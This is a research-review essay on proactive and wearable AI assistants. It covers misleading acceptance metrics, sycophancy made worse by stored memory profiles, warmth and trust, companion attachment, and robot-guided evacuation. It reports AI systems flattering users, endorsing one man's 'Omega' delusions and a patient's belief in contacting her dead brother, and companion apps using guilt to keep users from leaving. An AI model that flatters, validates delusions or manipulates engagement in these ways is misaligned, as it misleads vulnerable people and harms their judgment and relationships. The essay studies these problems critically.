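An assistant that waits to be asked can fail to help, because people often don't know that they need help. Liu, Karoui and colleagues cite survey research in which fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations, although many had already misunderstood the question. Similarly, a cook who is about to add salt for the second time won't ask whether she has already added it, so only an assistant that speaks first is likely to prevent the mistake.

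When an assistant speaks first, a vague prompt may not be enough. One participant in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) said "you actually have to tell me what I missed", because they hadn't known about the point missing from a draft. People who tried a wearable assistant in *ProAgent* (2025) likewise preferred facts, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to questions about whether they needed help. They often found those questions an unnecessary interruption.

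Many users like proactive assistance. In *Pro²Assist* (2026), 20 people tried AR glasses that followed their progress through a task. Ninety percent found the system useful, and people new to the task were especially positive. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of programmers, 66% said unrequested suggestions helped them finish faster. These figures reflect users' opinions, not the quality of the suggestions.

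Others object when a system interrupts them or misjudges what they want. Students surveyed for *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) were less willing to accept proactive tutoring if they found it annoying, and more willing if they thought it adapted to them. People also seem more accepting of help when the agent has read files or records before offering it. In *HALO* (2026), they judged 59% of responses acceptable when the agent had done so, compared with 41% when it hadn't. Adjusting for the situation and the model reduced the gap to about 9 percentage points.

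False or repeated alerts can also make people less likely to act on later ones, according to evidence Chen cites. A cook who has dismissed five pointless warnings may dismiss the sixth, about a burner she left on.

### Why accepted suggestions are a poor measure of benefit

Developers can easily count how often people accept a suggestion, but the acceptance rate can rise for reasons other than the help being useful. In the quiz study, the well-timed version made fewer offers to people who had declined them, while the mistimed version made more. That difference explains some of the gap between 68% and 39% acceptance, because making fewer offers to people who tend to decline would raise the rate even if the explanations were useless.

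People may also accept a suggestion because that is the easiest thing to do. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an editor displayed AI suggestions automatically, and some writers didn't feel they had a choice to make. One said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Others accepted text because it was well written, even though they only loosely agreed with it.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) argues that a user may reject a good proposal because they can't evaluate it. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), half of the writing suggestions were deliberately flawed, and students often rejected a flawed one for the wrong reason. These rejections would look like good judgment in the data, but the same students might miss the next flaw.

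The acceptance rate can be a badly misleading measure of how much an assistant helps. In a hypothetical example, a cook working alone would make 20 mistakes in a month. Assistant A makes 10 suggestions, all for things she was about to do anyway, and she accepts 9 (90%). Assistant B makes 40 suggestions and she accepts 16 (40%), of which 12 prevent a mistake, 2 cause one and 2 make no difference.

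| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions made | 10 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 40% |
| Mistakes prevented | 0 | 12 |
| Mistakes caused | 0 | 2 |
| Mistakes left in the month | 20 | 10 |
| Suggestions rejected | 1 | 24 |

B halves her mistakes, although its acceptance rate is less than half of A's. She might still reasonably prefer A if 24 unwanted interruptions annoy her more than 10 spoiled dishes, but the acceptance rate doesn't show which bothers her more. The rate also leaves out every moment when an assistant said nothing, including the 20 mistakes that A let pass.

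Gao and colleagues recommend testing whether people can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while continuing their task. For B, that would mean finding out whether the cook noticed that two accepted suggestions had caused mistakes, how soon she noticed, and whether she could still rescue the dish.

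## Does knowing more about the wearer make an assistant more sycophantic?

Months of stored conversations give an assistant many clues about what the wearer would like to hear. In tests of text chatbots, adding a short profile of the user often made the model agree with them more, sometimes much more. Adding long transcripts usually had a smaller effect. A wearable's summary of its owner may therefore affect sycophancy more than the amount it records, although none of these tests involved a worn device.

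### Why models flatter people

Developers refine a language model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the developer's software scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. Some of the scores reflect what people like, and people sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them, so training can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

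OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The report explains what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had probably contributed to the problem, but could not be sure because it had changed several things at once.

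Human approval may be a weaker cause of sycophancy than this episode suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets in which people had compared answers. (They did the work at Meta, which sells AI glasses.) People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

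The preference for agreeable answers also depended on who was judging. When a user made a mistaken moral claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Annotators from five countries, working on a project about diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Developers also use AI models as judges, and these can reward agreement without anyone intending it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write a scoring guide for "supportiveness", the guide penalised answers that challenged the user's position. They then trained a small model on guides for 20 such values, and it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained on guides for the opposite values. They had picked those 20 values because they expected this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement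 and sometimes lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that training on a scoring guide can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Taking someone's side or sharing their outlook

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery that protects a person's good opinion of themselves. *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of a person's viewpoint.

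Suppose a landlord leaves his sister's birthday party early and asks his earpiece whether that was rude. If it was rude and the assistant tells him he did nothing wrong, that is agreement sycophancy. He then asks about a proposed cap on rents. If the assistant describes the cap mainly as a burden on owners because his profile lists him as one, that is perspective sycophancy. He might find the second kind harder to notice, because the answer contains no praise and doesn't endorse anything he said.

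Jain and colleagues recruited 38 US college students to test whether personal context increases either kind. For two weeks, the students used a text chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI. They sent an average of 90 queries each, on subjects from coursework to travel.

The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They had adapted these from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers, counting one as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

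| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from excusing the user in 30% of its answers to excusing them in roughly 75%.

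It isn't clear that the models were using what they knew about the students. In the two models Jain and colleagues checked, sycophancy didn't rise with how accurately the model could describe a student's personality. Adding unrelated conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may have more influence than the personal context itself.

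In the test of perspective sycophancy, the students compared two short policy explanations on each of ten US political topics. One was written with their past conversations as context and the other without, and the students rated how closely each matched their own views. Context made no significant difference on average, but it did when a model could work out a student's politics. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model's guess was very accurate than when it made no guess.

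Two weeks of homework questions may reveal little about someone's politics, but a wristband that transcribes their dinner conversations would probably reveal much more. Ambient capture may therefore increase perspective sycophancy more than the other kind.

The study was small, and the conflicts weren't the students' own. Jain and colleagues also built their own simple memory system because they couldn't test the possibly more sophisticated ones inside commercial chatbots.

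### Is it the personal facts or the extra text?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a user's identity from the effect of added text. They used 3,298 messages written for invented users. Each message was designed to elicit agreement and labeled for whether agreement would be appropriate. They tested fourteen models on these messages, varying the text that came before each message. The long conversations in the table ran to about 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words.

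| Material placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of the same user, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 points |
| Profile of the same user, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| Long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
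| Long technical conversation alone | −1.45 points |

The models agreed inappropriately with roughly 22% of the messages without any added material, and a matching profile raised this to about 29%. Someone else's profile had little effect, which suggests the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message. But a long conversation with a different invented user also raised agreement a little, so personal talk may have an effect of its own.

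The profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the message. This matters for worn devices because they may place the memory profile close to each question. A three-week-old remark left in a transcript would probably have less influence.

Models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Even without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with those users 34% of the time, compared with 14% for users who seemed most open to disagreement.

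Personal details can make a model more independent. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented people along with their questions. When the person asked for personal advice, the description made the answers more emotionally validating, but the models also challenged the person's view of the problem more often. In debates, the descriptions made the models more open to the user's position. In a longer test of one model, arguments full of personal experience made it abandon its position more often than generic arguments did.

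Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role, which was adviser in one case and peer in the other. If they are right, the same profile could affect a device that acts as a coach differently from one that acts as a friend.

Kelley and Riedl also tested moral conflicts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, and found that a description of the user didn't change how often models held the user responsible. The results may differ because Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the description. If Jain and colleagues' instruction to personalise caused much of the increase in sycophancy, a wearable's maker could reduce sycophancy by rewriting any such instruction, without deleting the information the device stores about the wearer.

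### When a memory keeps the mistake but loses the correction

A memory profile can also cause sycophancy by recording a conversation badly. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user told an assistant a plausible but mistaken belief. They then asked a model a question that the belief would lead it to answer wrongly, giving it either the full conversation or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

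GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one on 5.7% of moral questions when it had the full conversation, and on 41.2% when it had notes from a system called Mem0. With two other systems, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. The rates were much lower on science and medical questions, rising from 1.1% with the full conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with these systems.

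Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the systems save short snippets of what the user said and discard the surrounding correction. In another version of the test, the assistant criticised the user's belief, but Mem0's notes still led to the mistaken answer 42.1% of the time. When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. Stored notes also led the model to the right answer in at least 72% of the moral cases where the user had been right and the model would otherwise have been wrong.

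The problem could be worse for a wearer who never discusses a belief with the assistant. If a woman tells a friend over lunch that antibiotics cure colds, her AI pendant might store the remark uncorrected. Months later, she could ask what to take for a cold and get an answer shaped by her mistake.

She might also misremember what she has told the device. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, includes a kind of sycophancy in which a model confirms a memory that it doesn't have. For example, an assistant might agree that she had mentioned paying the electricity bill when its records contained no such remark.

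Newer models do better on some of these tests, but not consistently. GPT 5.1 showed no significant increase in Jain and colleagues' study, and a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 points in the older GPT-4o Mini. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's moral mistake 40.2% of the time with Mem0's notes, compared with 1.6% with a full conversation. A low score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a device with its own memory system.

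*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found substantial sycophancy in GPT-5.4-mini even without a profile. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, the model's accuracy was 59.6%. An instruction to put accuracy before agreement raised that to 81.9%. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time.

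### What agreement does to people

People who discuss a quarrel with a chatbot that takes their side may come away surer that they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

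The effects on judgment were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, where people felt 43% and 62% more in the right. Neither a warm style nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed these judgments. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, so they may have mistaken its agreement for an independent opinion.

It is hard to tell how much of the 25% difference was due to flattery, because the study compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one. According to an earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference could therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues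 had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the critical chatbot wasn't necessarily more accurate.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how much money to share with someone else or how to invest. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with the chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's leaning. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using the chatbot than they did when deciding alone. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

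When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot much more sycophantic, it no longer clearly brought people's choices closer together, though it didn't push them apart either. The ordinary version probably gave enough useful information to outweigh its bias, since it also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. It might give less useful information in a family quarrel, where it would have only the user's account.

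The evidence from these studies on whether people like flattery is also mixed. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering chatbot to the critical one, but participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Naveed and Fain's study, about 400 people discussed policies with an assistant or got its feedback on emails. An assistant told to put accuracy first scored lower on respect and satisfaction than the ordinary version, while extra-flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary version.

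One explanation is that ordinary models already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, a company would gain little by adding flattery but might lose customers by removing it. Naveed and Fain's participants gained no clear benefit from the flattery they preferred. The versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails.

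### A man who wore the glasses all the time

In January 2026, the news site Futurism published Harrison Dupré's *A Man Bought Meta's AI Glasses, and Ended Up Wandering the Desert*. The article describes a man, identified only as Daniel, who developed delusions while using Meta's assistant on smart glasses and in messaging apps.

Daniel, a software architect of about 50, bought a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in January 2024. He says he wore them all the time and talked to their AI assistant for hours a day, including while he cooked or sat by the pool. That April, Meta added the assistant to Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and he began holding several conversations at once. In May he left his job to spend more time with it. He came to believe that he had a special role in uniting humans and AI, and he drove into the Utah desert at night to wait for aliens. The delusions have since faded,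 but he is heavily in debt, has depression and is estranged from his children.

The chat transcripts are the best evidence of what the assistant contributed. In them, Meta AI calls him "Omega", his name for this special role, and encourages his belief in it. In late June 2024, shortly before three in the morning, he wrote that he was living in a simulation, and the assistant called this "a profound realization". When he wrote about ending his life, some replies discouraged him and gave crisis line details, but most went along with his ideas.

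Whenever Harrison Dupré names the app used for a message, it is Messenger or WhatsApp. One message contains "on countering" instead of "encountering", which could be a dictation error, but Daniel could have dictated it to either his glasses or his phone. The account of long conversations through the glasses comes from Daniel's memory. His relatives describe the change in his behaviour and say he had no earlier history of mania or psychosis.

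The transcripts are therefore strong evidence that the assistant encouraged his delusions in text, but they don't show that the glasses caused or worsened them. He had recently stopped drinking after struggling with alcoholism, was isolated, and was sleeping much less. The glasses may have contributed by making it easy to start a conversation at any moment. Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist and psychosis expert commenting on the case, stressed how immersed Daniel had become. The article doesn't describe a stored profile of him, so it gives no evidence that personal context made the replies more sycophantic. Meta told Futurism that it trains its chatbots to direct people in crisis to help.

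*You're Not Crazy*, a clinical report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), describes a similar pattern without a worn device. They treated a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had no previous psychosis, but she had a history of depression and anxiety, took a prescribed stimulant and had gone without sleep. In the chat logs, ChatGPT warned that it could never replace her brother, but it also encouraged her search and told her, "You're not crazy."

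She recovered in hospital but became ill again three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and was again sleeping too little. She was also using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", but that evidently wasn't enough to protect her. Pierre and colleagues think sycophancy and immersive use may be warning signs, but a single case can't separate their effects from those of sleep loss, medication or an existing vulnerability.

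### Would a worn device flatter its owner more?

A wearable device could give the model far more personal material than the students' 90 queries did. This might not make it much more sycophantic, since Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles had a larger effect than full conversations in three of the five models. A year of recordings would then matter mainly through the profile the software extracts from them, and a longer recording doesn't necessarily produce a more flattering profile.

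Ambient capture might even reduce sycophancy in some cases. A chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel. If a man asks his wristband whether he was wrong to shout at his brother, the device may have a transcript of the whole argument, including an apology from his brother that the man has forgotten or left out. But if it has only a summary describing his brother as always criticising him, the assistant may have no better information than a chatbot given his complaint.

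Timing could make flattery more harmful. Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed past conflicts, whereas a man with an earpiece could ask for support on his brother's doorstep, moments before deciding whether to apologise. He might also ask several times a day. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of one conversation, so their results don't show whether the effect of repeated reassurance would grow or people would start to discount it.

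None of these studies measured sycophancy on a worn device, but researchers could adapt a test that Naveed and Fain used on text models. They described the same conflict to a model from each side and counted how often it cleared both people of blame. In the adapted test, two brothers could wear wristbands during an argument, and each could then ask his own device who was at fault. If each device cleared its wearer and blamed his brother, they couldn't both be right. The researchers could then delete the memory profiles and ask again, to see whether the devices still favored their wearers.

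## Do a warm voice, a companion role or a pet-like body raise trust?

An assistant can be warm without flattering anyone. For example, it can cheerfully tell a man through his earpiece not to eat a mushroom he has picked, even if he hoped to hear that it was safe. There is only weak evidence that a friendly manner alone makes people accept more wrong answers. One experiment with a text chatbot found that it did, but most studies of voices, companions and robotic pets have measured affection or loneliness instead.

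People can be fond of a device without believing what it tells them. A widow might enjoy her robotic cat and miss it during a repair, yet still call the pharmacist if it advised her to double her tablets. A questionnaire could measure how much she likes the cat, and her distress without it would indicate attachment, but neither would show whether she accepts its factual advice.

### What makes a machine seem human

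People apply social rules to computers even when they know nobody is there. Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026), in *If I Can See You*, summarise earlier research in which users were polite to computers, returned their favours and saw personalities in them. People also react to a virtual figure's gaze and feel uncomfortable when it stands too close.

A few minutes of typing can be enough to make a chatbot seem human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Afterwards, 68% rated it as humanlike and 75% as conscious. But when asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while about a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and more than a fifth mentioned the speed of the replies. This suggests that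 the first Friend pendant's slow replies would have made it seem less human, whatever its personality.

In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers varied the chatbot's manner. The most humanlike version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven reply times, and it expressed empathy and asked friendly questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. People rated the most humanlike version about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but not significantly more intelligent or competent.

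Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and a game played for money, and found that a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also did the work at Google, which sells chatbots. Still, *Personalized to Persuade* suggests that a name and a chatty tone may do little to increase reliance if they don't make the assistant seem more competent.

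### A friendly chatbot with wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether warmth affects what people believe. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, each with a chatbot's answer. They planned three right answers and three wrong ones per person. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy. They could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or use any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

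Some participants got a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. The warm chatbot's opening answers reworded the neutral ones, so the facts were the same. The warm answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

| What people did | Odds with the warm chatbot compared with the neutral one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.1 times as high | 0.03 |
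| Agreed with a right answer | 1.9 times as high | 0.06 |
| Chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 times as high | 0.35 |
| Opened a page that wasn't an AI tool | 0.6 times as high | 0.50 |

(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if warmth had no effect.)

Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but it was almost as large for right answers, so warmth may have made people more likely to agree with any answer. Across all answers, the odds of agreement were 1.6 times as high with the warm chatbot, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

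People agreed with more of the warm chatbot's wrong answers, but their accuracy did not clearly fall. Each question had four options, so some of those who followed the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The study may also have been too small to detect a fall in accuracy. People rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, so a comparison with a cold chatbot might have shown a larger difference.

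Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. Those who trusted chatbots more checked elsewhere much less, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so how the task went could have affected it. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". This is only one person's explanation, but it describes how constant availability might weaken the habit of checking.

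People were somewhat more likely to search the web when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot. That suspicion helped them reject wrong answers, but it also made them reject right ones. Searching ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people often settled for a single page that matched the chatbot's answer. People who tended to consult a second AI tool were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used it more than usual. Their advantage may therefore have come from other differences between them and the other participants, rather than from the second tool.

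The study probably understates blind trust. The researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, because they judged that these people hadn't made an effort. Some may have been careless about the survey, but others may accept a chatbot's answers just as readily at home. Participants also had a search button in front of them, which someone wearing an earpiece with their hands full would not have.

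### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Voice is the most obvious difference between many worn assistants and a text chatbot. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial of its effects on loneliness and dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's report, says that 2,539 people joined and 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some used text, some an emotionally distant voice and some a more engaging voice. The researchers also gave some people personal topics and others practical ones, and let the rest choose.

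In OpenAI's report, people who used ChatGPT with either voice were less lonely, less emotionally dependent on it and less prone to problematic use than people who used text for a similar length of time. But long use of the distant voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was.

A revised analysis in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the form of the chat, including voice, nor its topic had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. Each form had roughly 330 participants, so the study would probably have detected a large effect but could have missed a small one.

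Random assignment makes the voice and text groups similar at the start, but people then choose how long to talk, which weakens the earlier comparison. Suppose an engaging voice leads lonely people to talk for an hour, while only very lonely people type for an hour. Comparing people who spent an hour would then make voice look better than text, even if voice had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

The trial also shows that a voice isn't necessarily warmer than text. OpenAI used software to look for emotional cues in the chatbot's messages and found them more often in text than in either voice. The engaging voice used more of these cues than the distant one, but users didn't clearly respond with more emotion.

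Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. In OpenAI's report, the heaviest users socialised less by the end and had become more dependent. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common version among the heaviest tenth of users. Since people chose how much to use the chatbot, the trial can't show whether long use harmed them or whether people who were already struggling talked more. If long use does cause harm, an assistant that is always within earshot could make that harm more common.

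On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT caused these changes. The trial didn't measure how many wrong answers people accepted. People who trusted the chatbot more, and found it more socially attractive, tended to be more dependent on it.

### Company, comfort and attachment

A chatbot can be good company in the short term without making someone less lonely over time. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which some first-year students texted another student and others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed as an ideal supportive friend. Only texting a person reduced loneliness over time.

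Students have many potential friends nearby, so the result may not apply to someone who rarely leaves home. In Spill's reprint of the university's announcement, the study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, suggests that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, though the experiment didn't test this. An isolated man in his eighties may have nobody to text, so the fair comparison for him could be between talking to a device and talking to no one.

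In another study, Dunn and Dunigan Folk followed people over time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and greater use predicted more isolation four months later, but not a significant fall in their broader sense of social connection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less human contact. Neither link proves that the companion caused the harm, because something like a bereavement could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

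Other experiments vary how much the AI tries to form a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI were about 6 percentage points more inclined to want AI companionship in future. The effect was strongest when the AI was only moderately relationship-seeking. The study also recorded whether people said goodbye to the AI, as a behavioural sign of attachment, but on average this didn't differ clearly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Two measures of attachment can therefore give different results, and neither of these measures trust directly.

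*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion daily or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The paper also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt when users tried to say goodbye, and these tactics kept people engaged for longer. A wearable companion that used the same tactics could make its owner reluctant to take it off, whether or not they believed what it told them.

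### Robotic pets, plush toys and figures in the room

A pet-like body might strengthen attachment, since people can hold it and it shares their home. Companies already sell such devices. *Deco* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions LOVOT, a robot that learns its owner's routines, and Huawei's robotic pet Hanhan. It also cites research on children who played with Sony's robotic dog AIBO, most of whom attributed thoughts or feelings and some moral standing to it. A child who thinks a robotic dog can be sad might not want to switch it off. But the AIBO finding doesn't show whether children would trust a robotic dog to answer factual questions correctly.

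Jiang and colleagues tried to carry people's existing attachment to a cherished object over to software. They first interviewed nine adults about such objects, including a stuffed dog that a woman's partner had made in memory of her dead miniature pinscher. They then built Deco, a phone app that creates a digital version of the object with its own memories and activities. The physical object doesn't change, and its owner can still hold it.

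In a laboratory comparison, 25 people rated Deco, an app whose digital companion has a physical counterpart such as a soft toy, higher than a personalised digital companion without one, on measures including companionship and emotional bond. Another 17 people used Deco for a week and reported somewhat higher well-being afterwards, though with so few people and such a short trial, the improvement could reflect the app's novelty. Users knew the companion was software but still experienced it as alive. Someone who has slept beside a toy seal for years may feel affection for its digital version from the first day, before the app has given them any reason to rely on its answers.

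Mixed-reality glasses could give an AI companion a virtual body that the user can see. Chen, Zhan and Jin asked 17 people who had close relationships with AI companions to imagine this. For three weeks, participants kept a diary of moments when they might want their companion there. The researchers then edited the companion into participants' photographs and interviewed them about the edited images.

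Many participants expected a visible companion to feel more real and comforting, and some expected to trust it more. One man worried that if it pointed him in the wrong direction, he "might follow without questioning it", for example into traffic or away from an emergency exit. Another participant thought that a voice alone would keep reminding people that they weren't talking to a human.

A body could also put people off. One woman said she would be scared if a figure approached silently from behind, and she didn't want it in her bathroom, though she would happily text it from the bath. A man who pictured the companion in his kitchen wanted only a voice there, because a visible figure might distract him and make him burn dinner. These are all predictions from people who already liked AI companions, and none of them wore the glasses. People may be wrong about how they would react, as the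 pilots in the engine-fire test were.

### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on trust in a physical robot tested what people did. In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

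While the volunteers were in the conference room, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in. In the main experiment, all 26 people followed the robot, although half of them had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier.

In smaller follow-up tests, the robot failed in other ways. People questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

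The volunteers may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered. People may have known they weren't in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The researchers also suspected that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes.

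The robot had a job title, bright lights and pointing arms, and its appeal seems to have had little to do with charm. An illuminated arrow might have drawn people the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence about devices that seem to have an official role, such as an earpiece a hospital issues to its nurses, than about pet-like devices such as a robotic cat.

Giving reasons can add to a robot's influence. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a computer simulation in which a guide robot's directions differed from a crowd's movement. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. GPT-4's written explanations had a similar effect on the tutors and lay people who judged praise. An assistant with a plain voice and fluent reasons could therefore win more undeserved agreement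 than a charming one that gives no reasons.

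## Who can catch errors when the device keeps the record?

On Monday, a woman tells her brother she'll see whether she can drive their father to hospital on Friday. Her wristband's summary lists "Drive Dad to hospital, Friday" as a task. When she reads it on Thursday, she no longer remembers her exact words. She can trust her memory, ask her brother, or replay the audio if the device kept any.

In most of the experiments described so far, the user could check the correct answer against a source such as a gauge, a manual or a website. A private conversation usually leaves no such source, so the device's summary may be the only record of it.

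### What a watch made of a long weekend

In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) describes wearing a watch over the Thanksgiving weekend with test software that included Siri Recap, a feature that summarises nearby conversations. In a café that Monday, the watch summarised his chat with the barista and the barista's conversations with other customers. The summaries included the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox was typing at the time and hadn't consciously heard those details, so he had no memory to check them against. The barista could have corrected the summaries, but he didn't know they existed.

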